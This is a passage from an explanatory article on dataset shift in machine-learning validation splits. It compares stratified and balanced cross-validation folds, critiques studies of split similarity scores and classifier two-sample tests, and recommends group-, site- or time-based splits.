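| Standard stratified | 31.5% | 39.8% | 45.3% |
| MS-SCV | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

An experiment that found the same winner as the true comparison, but with a p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.01, counted as a failure. Even an experiment that differed from the truth only by a little random noise would pass about half the time, so the percentages in the third row don't mean that standard folds usually pick the wrong classifier. The differences between the rows are more informative. Balancing the inputs helped considerably with two folds but only slightly with ten. MS-SCV shows how much damage a severe shift can do, though a random assignment would almost never produce such folds.

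Balanced folds also gave stable averages after fewer experiments. With five folds repeated twice, DOB-SCV needed 33.5 experiments on average, standard folds 37.2 and MS-SCV 62.6. DOB-SCV needed about 10% fewer experiments than standard folds in all three designs, so a developer who prefers standard folds can make up the difference with a few more repetitions.

Balancing can also help when a model predicts a number instead of a class. Sáez and Romero-Béjar (2022), in *Impact of Regressand Stratification in Dataset Shift Caused by Cross-Validation*, sorted examples by outcome, cut the list into strata and spread each stratum evenly over the folds. They tested this on 28 datasets with five algorithms and 1,000 repetitions. More strata made the outcomes in training and test sets more alike, and the estimated errors were generally lower. They treat a lower estimate as a better one because they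 expect mismatched folds to make a model look worse than it is. But they didn't compare the estimates with an independent measure of the true error, and their method doesn't balance the inputs.

Angelike and Papenberg (2025), in *Preventing Dataset Shift During Cross-Validation*, did make that comparison using the error on unseen data. They formed folds by anticlustering, which makes groups as similar to each other as possible. For linear regression, balancing both the predictors and the outcome reduced the bias in the estimated error. The advantage shrank as $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variation that the model explains) increased, so balancing seems least useful when the model already predicts well.

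### Low similarity scores that chance can explain

In *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, Tan and Grellois (2026) argue that even stratified splits can leave the inputs badly matched. They split 15 public datasets 70:30 and measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples that takes all features into account together. They then compared it with the distances for 50 random reshufflings. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the split exceeds the reshuffled average, its similarity score is

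$$100\% \times e^{-\max(z,\,0)}.$$

Stratified splits scored 28.7% on a health survey, 20.4% on bank marketing data and 18.6% on recordings of brain activity. Tan and Grellois conclude that stratifying can introduce an imbalance across features.

The scores look much less alarming when converted back to $z$. A score of 28.7% means $z = 1.25$, and 18.6% means $z = 1.68$. If $z$ roughly follows a standard bell curve, a purely random split exceeds the first value about 11% of the time and the second about 5% of the time. Among 15 datasets, three or more scores of 28.7% or lower would occur by chance in about one study in five. The average score that chance alone produces is

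$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \int_0^\infty e^{-z}\varphi(z)\,dz = \tfrac{1}{2} + e^{1/2}\,\Phi(-1) \approx 76\%,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve and $\Phi(-1)$ is the probability of a value below −1. The study's averages were 78.9% for random splits and 80.2% for stratified ones, about what we would expect if nothing were wrong. Its target of 90% is higher than random splits can reach on average.

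The four lowest scores for stratified splits all came from the five largest datasets, which is harder to attribute to chance. Even on large datasets, a random split doesn't tend to match worse than its own reshufflings, so something in the computation seems a more likely cause than stratifying.

Tan and Grellois also propose swapping cases between the training and test sets until they match more closely. On the brain recordings, this raised the similarity score from 18.6% to 100%, but the best model's accuracy was 96.4% with either split. On the health survey, the score fell from 28.7% to 11.9%, although the paper lists this as an improvement.

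The study also includes methods that do create a shift. The Kennard–Stone method picks training cases that are as far apart as possible and leaves the rest for testing. Its average similarity score was 6.9%. On the brain recordings, accuracy was 70.0% with Kennard–Stone and 96.5% with a random split. On a set of heart failure records, it was 88.9% with Kennard–Stone and 76.7% with a random split. Tan and Grellois suggest that the wider coverage may have helped the model learn. But each method had its own test set, and the cases Kennard–Stone left for testing may have been easier.

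The performance comparisons are also noisy, because the researchers used only one random seed. On a dataset of irises, the random split gave an accuracy of 100% and the stratified split 91.1%, a difference of four flowers out of 45. The researchers also grouped the datasets by how well models did under random splitting. On average, every other method scored higher than random splitting in the low-scoring group and lower in the high-scoring group. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if all the methods were equally good.

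### What balance can't fix

A developer can balance only the variables that someone recorded. If the shelter never recorded the animals' ages, matching the training and test sets on weight matches them on age only to the extent that age and weight are related. Balancing each feature separately also allows combinations of features to differ, as with the cats and dogs whose backgrounds switched.

A split can look balanced because the same patients are in both parts. Suppose a hospital has five scans from each of 100 patients and splits the 500 scans at random, 80:20. For 99.8% of the test scans, the training set contains another scan of the same patient. A model can then score well by recognizing patients, which won't help with new ones. According to the documentation of SIAMCAT, a software package for microbiome data, naive splitting of dependent data can lead to poor results on external datasets.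 DOB-SCV can make the problem worse because it puts nearest neighbours in different folds, and two scans of one patient are often nearest neighbours.

Similar cases can have much the same effect even if they come from different sources. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) examines models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For one protein, a random split left 88% of the test samples highly similar to the training data. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on similar samples and 50% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy on that test set would be about 85%, but only 70% for a chemist whose new molecules are half similar and half dissimilar. The paper builds a test set with equal shares of low, medium and high similarity, so that the easy cases don't dominate the overall score.

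Both parts of a split also inherit any selection bias in the dataset. If hospital A treats mostly soldiers, a random split of its scans will usually put mostly soldiers in both the training and test sets. The two sets can match each other closely while neither resembles scans of nursing home patients. Even new data collected by the same written procedure may not match the old distribution, as the ImageNet replication showed.

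Dair, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Stress via Ambulatory ECG and GSR Data*, used data from wearable heart and skin sensors to detect stress. Their model was 90.77% accurate on a shuffled 80:20 split of a competition's training data. On the competition's separate test data, the same approach was 55.78% accurate, and their best entry reached 59.23%. They attribute the gap to covariate shift. The shuffled split may also have inflated the first figure, because the sensor features came from five-minute windows that overlapped by four minutes, so shuffling could have put nearly identical records in both parts of the split.

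A random split can favour a model that does worse on the target distribution. For a simulation in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021), researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 2,000 cases and tested them on 1,000 more from the same distribution. The logistic regression did no better than the forest by AUROC on this test set, but it did better when the inputs followed the target distribution. The researchers could detect this reversal by resampling the test set to imitate the target inputs. This requires knowing what the target inputs will look like, which a balanced split doesn't show.

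### Testing whether two samples differ

A *two-sample test* asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of machine learning in health care, mentions the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for single features, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For many features at once, a common approach is to train a classifier to guess which set each case came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for samples of equal size:

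1. Label the cases in one sample 0 and those in the other 1.
2. Shuffle them together and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the distributions are the same, the accuracy on $n$ held-out cases approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4n)$. With 100 held-out cases, an accuracy above 58.2% is significant at the 5% level. In one experiment, a small neural network always distinguished machine learning conference papers from different research areas, using 138 to 394 held-out papers. When both samples came from the same area, it raised a false alarm 0.2% of the time.

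A non-significant result doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write that a test may "accept" equality, but a footnote explains that they mean it fails to reject it. If the classifier's true accuracy is $0.5 + \epsilon$, the probability of detecting the difference at the 5% level is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{0.25 - \epsilon^2}}\right).$$

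If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test has a 26% chance of detecting the shift with 100 held-out cases and a 94% chance with 1,000. Reporting a confidence interval is more informative. If the classifier gets 54 of 100 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 44% and 64%. An accuracy of 64% would mean that the total variation distance is at least 0.28, and a better classifier might find a larger difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) says these tests don't suit small datasets, because only the held-out cases count toward the result.

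Accuracy can also be misleading when the samples differ in size. In an 80:20 split, a classifier that labels every case "training" is 80% accurate without having learned anything. It can be the most accurate classifier possible even when the distributions differ. Suppose training values are uniform between 0 and 10 and test values are uniform between 0 and 5. A value below 5 is still twice as likely to come from the training set, because that set is four times as large and half its values fall below 5. The most accurate classifier therefore labels every case "training", and its accuracy doesn't reveal that the distributions differ.

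*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests changing the classifier's cutoff. In this example, the classifier should label a value "test" whenever the probability of "test" exceeds 20%, the share of test values in the data. It then classifies all the test values and half the training values correctly, for an average rate of 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

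Dair and colleagues used a classifier to tell their training data from their test data, and it was 99% accurate. That is well above the 68% or so it would have scored by always answering "training". But the test is valid only if the cases are independent. If one person's records are mostly in the training data, the classifier can learn to recognize that person and label their other records as training data, even if both groups of people came from the same population. The classifier may also have used missing values, since one set of heart features was missing from 11.75% of the training minutes but only 5.00% of the test minutes.

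If the developer split the data at random, a two-sample test mostly checks the software that made the split. The null hypothesis is true by construction if the cases are independent, so a significant result is either a false alarm or a sign of a mistake, such as a shuffle that didn't run. The test is more useful for comparing the training data with recent deployment data. Even then, *MLHOps* advises checking that a measure of drift corresponds to real differences in performance, since a classifier may have detected something harmless, such as a new file format.

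### When balancing goes too far

The best argument for balancing is that it gives a small test set less room to be unrepresentative. The average weight of 20 random animals differs from the population average by a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. If the 20 matched the whole dataset of 100 perfectly, this would fall to $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.10. *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2026) recommends a method called SPlit, which chooses the test set $X$ with the smallest energy distance from the full dataset $Y$:

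$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert.$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further draws from the same sets. A low value requires test cases that are close to the data as a whole but spread out among themselves. The paper also reports that cross-validation needs fewer folds with Data Twinning, a faster relative of SPlit, than with random splitting, which helps when training the model for each fold takes a lot of compute.

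But balancing doesn't remove the remaining 0.10, which comes from having only 100 animals. Ten balanced splits that all give an accuracy close to 90% don't prove that the shelter knows the accuracy precisely. The splits agree partly because they were balanced, and they all reuse the same animals. The next 100 animals could be quite different. The usual margin of error for 20 independent test cases doesn't apply either, because the method chose the cases as a balanced set.

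Balancing may remove some of the variation that the test should measure. If the shelter takes in 20 animals a month, some months will bring mostly large dogs. Random test sets of 20 show how much the model's accuracy might vary from month to month, but balanced ones hide this variation because each has roughly the average mix of animals. Redrawing the split whenever a feature looks uneven has a similar effect.

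A developer with a small dataset can sensibly stratify by class and perhaps by one or two features known to affect the model's errors. They can then repeat the cross-validation with different random folds to see how much the result depends on the split.

### Splitting by group, site or time

The split should imitate the difference between the data the developer has and the data the model will meet.

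| The model will be used on | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Independent new cases from the same source | Random, stratified by class |
| New patients with several scans each | All of a patient's scans in one part |
| Patients at other hospitals | Whole hospitals held out |
| Next year's patients | Earlier cases for training, later ones for testing |

The same kind of data can need different splits, depending on how the model will be used. A stress monitor for new customers should be tested on people absent from the training data. A monitor that first calibrates itself on its wearer will then be used on the same person, so the developer should train on each person's earlier recordings and test on later ones. If the recordings overlap, the developer should also leave a gap between the two periods.

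These splits usually produce larger differences than random ones. With eight hospitals for training and two for testing, the gap between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation $\sqrt{1/8 + 1/2} \approx 0.79$ times the standard deviation between hospitals. A developer shouldn't rebalance the groups to remove this gap, because a new hospital will differ in the same kinds of ways. But two hospitals are a very small sample, however many scans they have. Holding out each hospital once and reporting all ten results would show how much performance varies between hospitals.

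Recorded groups, such as hospitals, may not match the cause of the shift. If two hospitals use the same scanner and have similar patients, testing across them is easy, and replacing the scanner at one of them can cause a larger shift than moving between them. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need group labels. It clusters the data to make the training and validation sets as different as possible, while controlling their sizes and class shares.

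This is nearly the opposite of DOB-SCV, which helps to estimate performance on more data of the same kind. The clustering method helps to choose a model that will cope with a shift. Because its validation set is deliberately mismatched, a model's score on that set is a poor estimate of its performance on ordinary cases. The mismatch may also be of the wrong kind. If the clusters separate light animals from heavy ones, the shelter will choose a model that copes with unusual weights, which may not help when the next shift is a change of camera.
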